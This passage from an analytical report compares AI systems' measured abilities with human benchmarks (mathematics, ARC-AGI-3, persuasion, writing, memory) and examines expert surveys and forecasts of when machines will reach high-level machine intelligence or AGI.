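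Google DeepMind's 2026 list of cognitive abilities (Burnell et al.) also has ten domains. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) reports that DeepMind published such a list with a $200,000 contest to create evaluations, which suggests that much of the list still lacks good tests.

### Results for nine other abilities

Separate studies provide more recent evidence on some abilities, and almost none on others:

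| Ability | Human comparator | Latest result found | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | International Mathematical Olympiad contestants | Gold-medal score | July 2025 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | People, who can solve all of them | 62.7% | September 2026 |
| Persuasion by text | Elite debaters | AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more | June 2026 |
| Word-association creativity | 100,000 people | Above average, below the best | 2026 |
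| Short-story writing | Authors of three stories | AI stories rated 6% higher for quality | August 2026 |
| Learning on the job | A new employee | No standard test | – |
| Storing long-term memories | A well-educated adult | 0 out of 10 | October 2025 |
| Manual skill | The full range of human ability | Level 2 out of 5 | November 2024 |
| Reliable work over days | Skilled professionals | 50% success on tasks of at least 16 hours | May 2026 |

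**Mathematics and puzzles.** In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. About one contestant in 12 wins gold, but the contestants are school pupils. The hardest part of FrontierMath, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, is meant to challenge professional mathematicians. The best score on that part was about 5% in July 2025. Agentic Phenomenology gives 35.4% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, and in September the technology site QbitAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

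Repairs to the test may account for part of that rise from 5% to 97.6%, but they can't account for most of it. Epoch AI's June 2026 update corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 of the original 50 problems in the hardest part. These scores have no human baseline, and a single mathematician would probably struggle with problems from so many specialities.

In ARC-AGI-3, the test-taker plays a small computer game without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. When ARC Prize released them in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September.

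ARC Prize also reports that Astra scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own tools for managing what it had seen so far. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models, but 99.9% may matter more to users who have those tools.

**Persuasion.** *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, randomly chosen members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

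The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which an AI had to roughly match the speed and length of the debaters' replies. It faced debaters who had spent about eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them. The two sides tied, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

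The AI matched some of the best human debaters when it wrote as little as they did, and beat them when it could write more. A political campaign would have no reason to limit its chatbot's output. The debaters produced only about 34 words a minute, including time to read and think. People talk much faster than that, so the debaters might do better in a spoken argument, which the study didn't test.

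The AI was also better at changing people's behaviour. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children.

**Creative writing.** *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* compared models with 100,000 people at naming ten words that differ as much as possible in meaning. The best models scored higher than the average person but lower than the most creative people. The meme study found a similar pattern.

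Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, of Villanova University, asked 1,682 adults to judge short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each person read one story, sometimes with a false label saying who wrote it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. Readers still valued human authorship more.

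This study is weaker than its number of readers suggests. About 280 people per story is enough to measure how much readers like that story, but three stories are far too few to represent human writing. If six equally talented writers each submitted a story, and three of the stories were randomly labelled "AI", those three would take the top three places one time in 20.

Expert readers can also disagree with the public. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns authors voice even experts prefer it* reports that experts judged human stories better than those AI wrote from simple instructions, while many ordinary readers preferred the AI's. After researchers trained the AI on particular authors' books, even the experts often preferred its writing. Training had a similar effect on judging cartoon captions.

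**Memory and learning on the job.** GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it couldn't reliably do things like recall the ending of a draft someone had shown it the day before. Developers work around this by giving a model all the relevant text again or letting it search saved documents. *A Definition of AGI* argues that these methods hide the weakness, and that rereading everything takes a lot of computing power and won't work for projects that build on weeks of experience.

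People use diaries and shopping lists too, and models would score higher on a test that allowed notes. A model can also learn something about a job from notes, as happened when RCAFlow diagnosed computer outages. But a new employee also learns things that nobody writes down, and works out which earlier lessons still apply. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from about early 2025, gives the example of a software support worker who has to keep up with new features and bugs. Its author knew of no benchmark for this kind of continuous learning.

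**Work over days.** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. It measures length by the time a skilled human would need, and calls the result the model's time horizon. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

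A 50% horizon of 16 hours gives little assurance to an employer who needs a week of dependable work. If a model with that horizon were equally likely to fail at any point in a task, it would complete a 40-hour task 18% of the time (0.5 raised to the power of 40 ÷ 16), and would have a 90% success rate only on tasks of up to about two and a half hours. Real failures don't follow this rule exactly, because a model may notice and correct its mistakes.

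### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test than to give it a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. He thought evolution was the reason. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains do it well and without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard. The idea that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox.

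Some of the results above fit it well. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for keeping a musical beat or for visual reasoning, which includes imagining how a shape would look after being turned. It also scored zero for the kind of memory that lets almost anyone recall what a friend told them yesterday.

Other results don't fit the pattern that what is easy for people is hard for machines. GPT-5 got all four points for recognising speech, which young children learn without lessons. The OECD gave AI the same rating for problem solving as for manipulation. People can easily solve the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, but the best AI score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, so abilities that are easy for people may not stay hard for machines for long.

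The paradox may also seem more general than it is because people remember the surprising cases, such as a machine that can prove theorems but can't fold a shirt. Nobody is surprised that machines can add two and two, which people also find easy, or that they can't reliably predict next year's share prices, which people can't do either.

The availability of examples and feedback probably explains the pattern better than evolution does. Developers can train a model on vast numbers of transcribed recordings, and a computer can check many mathematical answers. No comparable collection records how much force a hand uses to peel an egg, and practising on real eggs is slow and messy for a robot. Second Thoughts similarly argues that AI advances fastest on tasks where success is easy to measure. The rapid improvement at software repair fits this explanation.

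Data can't be the whole explanation, however, because models have an enormous number of pictures to learn from and GPT-5 still couldn't solve the visual puzzles.

The evidence on manual skill is the weakest in the table. The OECD's rating is from 2024, and *A Definition of AGI* excludes physical skills. Robots may have improved considerably since 2024 without either inventory recording it.

### What the lists leave out

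Second Thoughts objects that nobody has properly described what people do all day, let alone measured it. For example, a parent planning a child's summer has to find out what the child enjoys, compare the dates and age limits of several camps, and fit them around the plans of relatives and friends. This requires knowing whom to ask, when to chase someone who hasn't replied, and when a guess is good enough. A model could do well on separate tests of language, memory and planning and still fail at this task, for instance by choosing a camp that closed last year.

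The essay lists other abilities that tests tend to miss, such as setting priorities, knowing when to ask for help and noticing that a plan isn't working. It is too old to show that current models lack them. Its criticism of tests still applies, because most of the results above come from conversations, puzzles or pieces of writing that take a person minutes or hours.

A mathematician who read the essay replied that mathematical research already demands judgement, memory and the ability to manage complexity. If so, a machine that settled a major open question would have shown many of the supposedly missing abilities. But the mathematician distinguished research from exam questions written by someone who already knows the answer, and FrontierMath's problems are closer to exam questions.

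*A Definition of AGI* measures what educated people have in common and deliberately leaves out the specialised knowledge that makes someone employable. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers don't fill most jobs with people chosen at random. An AI that scores 100 points might therefore be as capable as a well-educated adult and still be unqualified for that adult's job.

The OECD replies that a short list has advantages over a complete one. A modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, most of which need several abilities at once, so a list of tasks would be too long to follow. Human abilities also stay much the same from year to year. A scale that ends at full human ability remains informative until machines reach that level, whereas an ordinary benchmark becomes useless once every model scores close to 100%.

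An incomplete list of human abilities can still be useful for tracking machines' progress, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too low still shows whether someone is losing weight. But a list that omits half of what workers do could show steady improvement without showing how close machines are to replacing anyone.

Even tracking progress requires both the list of abilities and the scoring to stay fixed. If the OECD raises AI's rating for social interaction from level 2 to level 3, the machines may have improved, or a new group of experts may be more generous. The experts could check by rating the 2024 systems again alongside the new ones.

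## Forecasts for single abilities, and how they turned out

A fixed list of tasks can also show whether forecasters were right. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, and has kept most of the questions the same. The earliest forecasts are now ten years old, so many of the predicted dates have arrived.

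### Four surveys of AI researchers

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, machine learning researchers judged when each of 32 tasks would be feasible for a well-resourced laboratory. Each researcher answered questions about four of the tasks, chosen at random. One task was to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".

Some respondents gave years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the others gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

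AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024:

| Survey | Researchers invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Half of those who had published at two leading conferences | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Those who had published at five leading conferences or in a leading journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | The same six venues, a year later | 2,052 | 10% |

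The 2023 survey added seven tasks, for a total of 39, and each task received about 250 forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers decided to pay everyone $50 after comparing response rates in a paid and an unpaid trial group. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reports that the 2024 results did not appear until September 2026, after the organisers had removed people invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents.

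The respondents may not be typical of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But they probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts finds people to invite through publication venues where those companies now publish less. In 2023, the share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among those who didn't reply. Researchers inside the leading companies may know about systems that nobody outside has seen, so having too few of them could make the forecasts too late.

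*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a related 2019 survey, run by a team that included two of the people behind the 2016 survey. It asked when something would be publicly achieved rather than when it would be feasible, so its dates can't be treated as a single series with those from AI Impacts.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives only three points per task, such as a 10% chance within two years, 50% within seven and 90% within 15. To get the group's median date, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

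In 2023, the researchers discarded 555 careless answers in which the probability fell over time. It cannot fall, because a task that is feasible within ten years is also feasible within 20. The researchers counted "never" as 100 million years.

Each curve starts at the date of the survey, so the group's forecast always lies in the future, even for tasks that machines can already do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that the organisers kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought machines had already done it.

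Of the 18 tasks that the paper compares with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the new surveys, despite seven years of rapid progress. In 2016, the respondents who gave years had given nine of the 32 tasks an even chance of being achieved by 2022 or sooner. By the time of the later surveys, those dates had to move back, either because the task had taken longer than expected or because the method can't record that it is finished. The later dates therefore don't necessarily show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

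### The nearest tasks to jokes, sarcasm, faults and lies

None of the 39 tasks mentions jokes, sarcasm or lie detection. Fault-finding appears only in one narrow task, added in 2023, which requires a machine to find and patch a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users. The group forecast at least a 50% chance of this by 2033. One clear success would be enough, and models that can already repair most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified may well be capable of it.

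For the other abilities, the closest tasks from 2016 are rough substitutes at best:

| Ability | Nearest task | Even chance by | Chance of being feasible by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2046 | 1% |
| Sarcasm | Handle a bank's telephone calls as well as human staff, without annoying customers more | 2022 | 40% |
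| Troubleshooting | Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert who has internet access | 2026 | 50% |
| Lie detection | Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% |

The two columns of forecasts come from different respondents, those who gave years and those who gave probabilities.

The task counts as troubleshooting only because one of its two sample questions is "What does it mean if my lights dim when I turn on the microwave?" The survey describes such questions as easy to answer with Google, so a machine could answer them well and still be unable to diagnose an unusual fault.

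Poker involves deception, but a player can handle bluffs well without knowing who is bluffing. If a player bets $100 into a $100 pot, an opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200, so calling breaks even if the bet is a bluff one time in three. If exactly a third of a program's bets in this spot are bluffs, its opponent can't gain by calling more or less often. The program can work out when to call in a similar way, without reading anyone's face. An early date for poker is therefore no guide to when machines will be able to tell that a witness is lying.

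Asking when machines will be able to do a job can give a misleading forecast for an ability the job requires. AI Impacts notes that forecasts for the occupation "math researcher" should be later than forecasts for the task of mathematical research, because the job includes more than the task. Researchers would presumably also give a later date for replacing comedians than for writing a joke as funny as a comedian's.

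### One question, two dates

In 2016, researchers who gave years usually expected machines to manage tasks sooner than those who gave probabilities. For a task that involved writing a history essay at secondary-school level, those who gave years put an even chance of success at 2023, while those who gave probabilities put it 13 years later, at 2036.

The respondents who gave years put 28 of the 32 tasks at an even chance of being feasible by 2026. The exceptions were translating a newly discovered language, writing a bestseller, winning a university mathematics contest and proving publishable theorems. The other respondents' median probabilities for 2026 add up to 12.9, which implies that only about 13 of the tasks would be feasible by then.

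The organisers assigned people to the two forms of the question at random, so the two groups probably held similar views about AI. Perhaps people asked for a year find it hard to think beyond the next decade or two, and people asked for a probability avoid high numbers for anything that sounds difficult. Saying that researchers in 2016 predicted a machine-written essay by 2023, or by 2036, is misleading without stating which form of the question they answered.

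The pattern has exceptions. Respondents who gave probabilities thought machines had a 60% chance of being able to imitate a particular singer within ten years, while those who gave years thought the chance would reach 50% in ten years.

### Seven tasks after ten years

The survey had no judge to decide when a task had been achieved, so the verdicts below rest on other evidence, and some are open to dispute.

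| Task | Even chance by | Chance of being feasible by 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2023 | 25% | Almost certainly achieved |
| Translation as good as that of a bilingual person with no training as a translator | 2023 | 50% | Probably achieved |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 5% | Very probably achieved |
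| Beating the best Go players after playing only as many games as they have | 2024–25 | 10% | No clear demonstration |
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 27.5% | Unsettled |
| Book or story good enough for the bestseller list | 2046 | 1% | Unsettled |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 55% | Probably not achieved |

**School essays.** *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing, so the model should be able to write a good school essay. Plagiarism detectors look for copied passages, and a newly written essay needn't contain any. Software that tries to recognise AI writing is a separate obstacle, which the question didn't mention. Machines probably reached this standard between 2023 and 2025. That is close to the date from the respondents who gave years, and at least ten years before the even-chance date from the others.

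**Translation.** To meet the survey's modest standard, a machine must translate as well as a person who speaks both languages but has never learned to translate. It must do this for most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Leading language models probably meet the standard, since they write fluently in all of these languages. A proper test would have bilingual readers compare human and machine translations without knowing which is which.

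**Mathematics.** The researchers' clearest mistake was in mathematics. They gave machines a 5% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2026, and an even chance only by 2051. The Putnam is a contest for talented young mathematicians, and its problems have known solutions. In 2024, the AI system AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and other systems reached gold a year later. GPT-6 Astra's score on the hardest part of FrontierMath makes it very likely that machines can match the best Putnam entrants, though the Olympiad medals alone don't prove it.

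In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove theorems worth publishing.

**Go.** A program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, so without the limit on training games, the forecasters would have been predicting something that had already happened. The limit makes the task far harder. By the survey's estimate, AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, about 2,000 times as many as the 50,000 Lee had probably played in his life.

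No program trained on so few games appears to have beaten the best players in a public match. This is only weak evidence that the task isn't feasible, because a laboratory that wants the strongest possible program has no reason to restrict its training. The question is about efficient learning rather than skill at Go, and people still learn more efficiently than machines in many areas.

**Hit songs.** The 2016 survey included two music tasks. One was to produce a song good enough to reach the Top 40, and the other was to produce a song that experienced listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. Respondents who gave years put both at a 50% chance by 2026. In 2023, the group's forecast for the second task was at least a 50% chance by 2028.

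A listening test could settle the question about imitation. The Top 40 is a poor test of the other question, because a song's position depends on promotion and the singer's fame as well as its quality. A machine's song could miss the chart for lack of promotion, or reach it because people were curious.

**Bestsellers.** The same problem affects books, since many good novels never become bestsellers. In 2016, researchers gave machines a 1% chance of writing a bestseller by 2026. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected it within ten years. Among respondents who gave years, the typical wait for a 50% chance fell by about six years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.7 years). This was the largest fall for any of the 32 tasks, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

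The studies in which readers preferred AI writing suggest that the forecast of 2046 was too late. But those studies used short pieces, and keeping readers interested for 400 pages is harder. The survey also counted a short story only if it could have reached the bestseller list.

**Physical work.** In November 2024, the OECD rated AI only level 2 out of 5 for handling objects. That was about three years after the date by which forecasters had given machines an even chance of folding laundry. The standard includes speed, so a robot that took five minutes to fold a shirt perfectly would fail. Robots may have improved since then, but the respondents who gave years were probably too optimistic.

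The 2023 survey added a harder physical task: wiring a new house, given a one-sentence instruction and the same information a human electrician would get. It was one of only six tasks the group expected to take more than ten years, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

Researchers surveyed in 2016 who gave probabilities thought machines were 11 times as likely to fold laundry like a shop worker by 2026 as to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. Machines seem to have matched the Putnam entrants but not the shop workers. The researchers apparently judged difficulty partly by how hard the tasks are for people, despite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines and vice versa.

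The researchers' forecasts were too early for some abilities and too late for others, so it would be wrong to move a forecast for humour or lie detection earlier just because experts supposedly always underestimate AI.

### A bet about knowing when to laugh

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about language models, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on how many of ten difficult tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. One task involves watching a film and knowing when to laugh, which is closer to a sense of humour than anything in AI Impacts' surveys.

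One way to judge this fairly would be to record when a cinema audience laughs and ask a model to mark the same moments. Suppose the audience laughs 40 times, and the model marks 50 moments and catches 32 of the laughs. Its precision is 0.64 and its recall is 0.80, for an F1 score of 0.71. Whether that is good depends on how well one person could predict the same laughs, since a viewer with an unusual sense of humour might score lower.

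The choice of film matters too. In a broad comedy, the actors often pause after a joke, and a model could learn to mark the pauses. A drama in which people laugh twice, once from nerves, would be a much better test, but two laughs are too few to give a reliable score.

The deadline is more than a year away, so the bet remains open.

### Forecasts for the next year

Forecasts for the coming year are easier to check, particularly when they concern a published score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions about METR's time horizons for software tasks. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. Experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) and members of the public predicted the longest horizon by the end of the year, and when it would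 reach eight hours:

| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Even chance of eight hours by |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups nearly agree about 2026 but differ by up to nine years on the second question. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts' date of 2030 therefore implies that progress will slow, and the public's date implies that it will almost stop. Respondents may have good reasons to expect this, or they may not have compared their two answers.

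The end-of-year forecasts can't be checked until 2027. Some respondents had more information than others, because METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, towards the end of the survey.

Forecasts for 2025 can already be checked. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people, run from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. One question was about the best score AI would achieve by the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems created by METR. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, so later respondents had a useful clue about 2025.

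Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks forecasts from what appears to be the same survey. It finds that people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 were only slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A year of real results may not show which side was right, because people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what will follow from them. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They differ partly over whether large improvements on benchmarks will lead to equally large effects in the world, and forecasting benchmark scores can't test that.

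The forecasters had mixed results predicting OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. Those ratings are harder to predict than a test score, because a forecaster has to guess both what a model will be able to do and how cautiously the company will classify it. OpenAI may rate a model's abilities as "High" because of a clear result or as a precaution.

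## Forecasts for general competence

If machines can do every task by a given year, they can do each one by then. So anyone who thinks machines have an even chance of doing every task by 2042 must give them at least an even chance of matching people at writing jokes, or at spotting lies, by that year. They may expect either ability much sooner, because the date for every task depends on the last task machines master.

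Forecasts of when machines will reach general competence range from "already" to the end of the century. The dates differ because forecasters disagree about AI and because they have answered different questions.

### What each definition requires

In AI Impacts' surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than humans.

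The Forecasting Research Institute asks instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute uses professionals' 2025 performance as the standard, so it won't rise if AI makes people better at their jobs.

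These definitions require different things of the four abilities:

| Ability | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Forecasting Research Institute's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | Write better jokes than human workers | Do the jobs of comedy writers and comedians | Beat nine in ten comedy writers |
| Sarcasm | Recognise it in speech as well as writing | Recognise it well enough for jobs such as answering customers' calls | Much the same |
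| Troubleshooting | Find and repair faults of every kind | Do the jobs of programmers, mechanics and laboratory technicians | Find and repair faults in software, but not fit a new pump |
| Lie detection | Beat human workers, including skilled investigators | Do the jobs of detectives and fraud investigators | Perhaps none |

The last entry is "perhaps none" because of the 90% rule. If a fraud investigator's job consists of 20 non-physical tasks, a system could fail at two of them, including judging whether a claimant is lying, and still qualify. HLMI allows no such exceptions, though a machine would need only a modest score to beat most people at judging strangers' honesty.

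### The AI Impacts dates

AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports the combined forecasts for HLMI from all four surveys and the latest combined forecast for full automation. The two earlier dates for full automation come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Years away | Even chance of full automation by |
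|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2059 figure comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), while the later paper implies 2060. For 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median of 100 years until a 50% chance of full automation. That figure doesn't belong in the same column because it is the median of individual answers, not a combined forecast.

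The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier with every new survey. This is weaker evidence of a trend than it looks. If each of the three revisions had been equally likely to go either way, all three would still have gone in the same direction one time in four. Researchers who expect their date to keep moving earlier ought to move it now.

The newest answers are also nearly two years old. They date from December 2024, before GPT-5 and later developments. The respondents probably included too few people from the leading AI companies.

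### Two similar questions, 56 years apart

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. Adamczewski argues that forecasts for the two should in principle be the same, but the researchers' dates in the latest survey are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, but think the definitions and wording contribute to it.

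The gap doesn't come from the way AI Impacts combines the answers, because it is already there in the raw data. Adamczewski lists the middle answer to each question in the 2023 survey, in which half the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
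| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Respondents put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 20 years away when asked for a year, and 40 years away when asked for a probability. For full automation, one group put an even chance 70 years away, while the other saw only a 10% chance within 50 years. A journalist could truthfully report the survey as either "human-level AI by 2043" or "only a 10% chance that AI will be able to do every job by 2073".

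AI Impacts told respondents to assume no major disruption to science when they forecast HLMI, but not when they forecast full automation. This difference in wording can't explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. If someone believed there was a 20% chance of a disaster that ended progress for good, taking it into account would lower a 50% forecast only to 40%.

Respondents also answered questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and lorry driver, before being asked about full automation. Thinking about a surgeon may remind people of difficulties they overlook when they read "every task".

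Other respondents may have thought the question was about when employers will actually replace all workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment", although AI Impacts tells respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Since forecasting specialists can misread the question this way, researchers partway through a long survey could too.

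AI Impacts could test the second explanation by asking some respondents about HLMI after the questions on occupations. Until someone does, there is no good reason to treat either 2042 or 2098 as the researchers' real opinion and the other as a mistake. The gap has narrowed from about 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest survey.

### Combining the two answers

Most people hear only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both.

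He therefore proposes a single estimate that gives both questions equal weight. With the 2023 answers, the estimate is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

He also combines people's answers differently from AI Impacts, which averages everyone's probabilities for each year. With that method, a minority with extreme views can keep the average low. If a fifth of respondents think that full automation will practically never happen, the average can't reach 80% until everyone else is certain. For the 2023 respondents, the average chance of full automation reaches 80% only in 2843.

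Adamczewski uses the median probability instead of the average, which can change the result a great deal. If five people put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 95%, the average is about 32% and the median is 5%. He has very low confidence that the median is better, and chose it mainly for convenience.

The disagreement among respondents is more informative than any of these dates. A quarter of them put the probability of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Adamczewski would rather people quote two points, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, than a single median year.

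His estimate is a compromise between two incompatible answers, and weighting them differently would move it by decades. It is also out of date, because the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation have both moved earlier since 2023. The same method would probably now give a year somewhat before 2073.

### Asking a panel what it will believe

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. Unlike AI Impacts, it asked whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in what year. The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

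Because of the condition, 2050 is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying by the 80% gives a rough idea of what they believe overall:

Chance by 2039 = 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

Chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

Chance by 2065 = 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

On these figures, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

A more serious objection is that the panellists were forecasting their own future opinions. If a system met the definition in 2040, they would still need evidence that it outperformed tax lawyers, comedy writers and people in every other desk job, and might not agree until years later. They could also agree too soon, if an impressive system persuaded most of them before anyone had checked every occupation. However, a vote can settle their question, whereas AI Impacts has no way to declare that HLMI has arrived.

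Forecasts of what a panel will think are also easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the same panel's first results, says that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, including prize-worthy novels written by AI. A reader objected that the experts were probably estimating the share of panellists who would call progress rapid, not the chance that it would be. An expert could expect 23% of panellists to call progress rapid while being quite sure that they would be wrong.

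AI Impacts' respondents expected HLMI eight years sooner than the panel expected the institute's AGI, even though they answered more than a year earlier, when AI was less capable. This is surprising because HLMI includes physical work and allows no failures, so it should be harder to reach than AGI, at least for the four abilities here. The requirement to beat the 90th percentile and the wait for panellists to agree may explain some of the gap. The two groups may also have different views about AI.

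### Forecasts of a few years

Prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power mostly centre on the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, runs some of the best-known questions. Its main question on general AI requires a single system to pass several tests, including assembling a model car and holding a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. Judges could use jokes and sarcasm to identify the machine, but the tests don't require it to detect lies.

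The people who took the AI Futures Project's survey about progress in 2025 expected HLMI by 2030, but the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. That definition leaves out physical work, so the 2030 date isn't a more optimistic answer to AI Impacts' question. The participants' median predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Their accuracy on benchmarks only slightly supports their date for HLMI, because people who expected HLMI much later predicted the scores almost as well.

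Some researchers think AGI is already here. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 of them between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the answers:

- 22.3% said that AGI exists.
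- 24.3% expected it within two years.
- 19.4% expected it in three to five years.
- 3.9% said that it was impossible.

The first two groups make up 46.6%, so the middle respondent expected AGI in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031. The poll is so small that even if Cybernews had chosen researchers at random, the true share who think AGI exists could be from about 14% to 30%.

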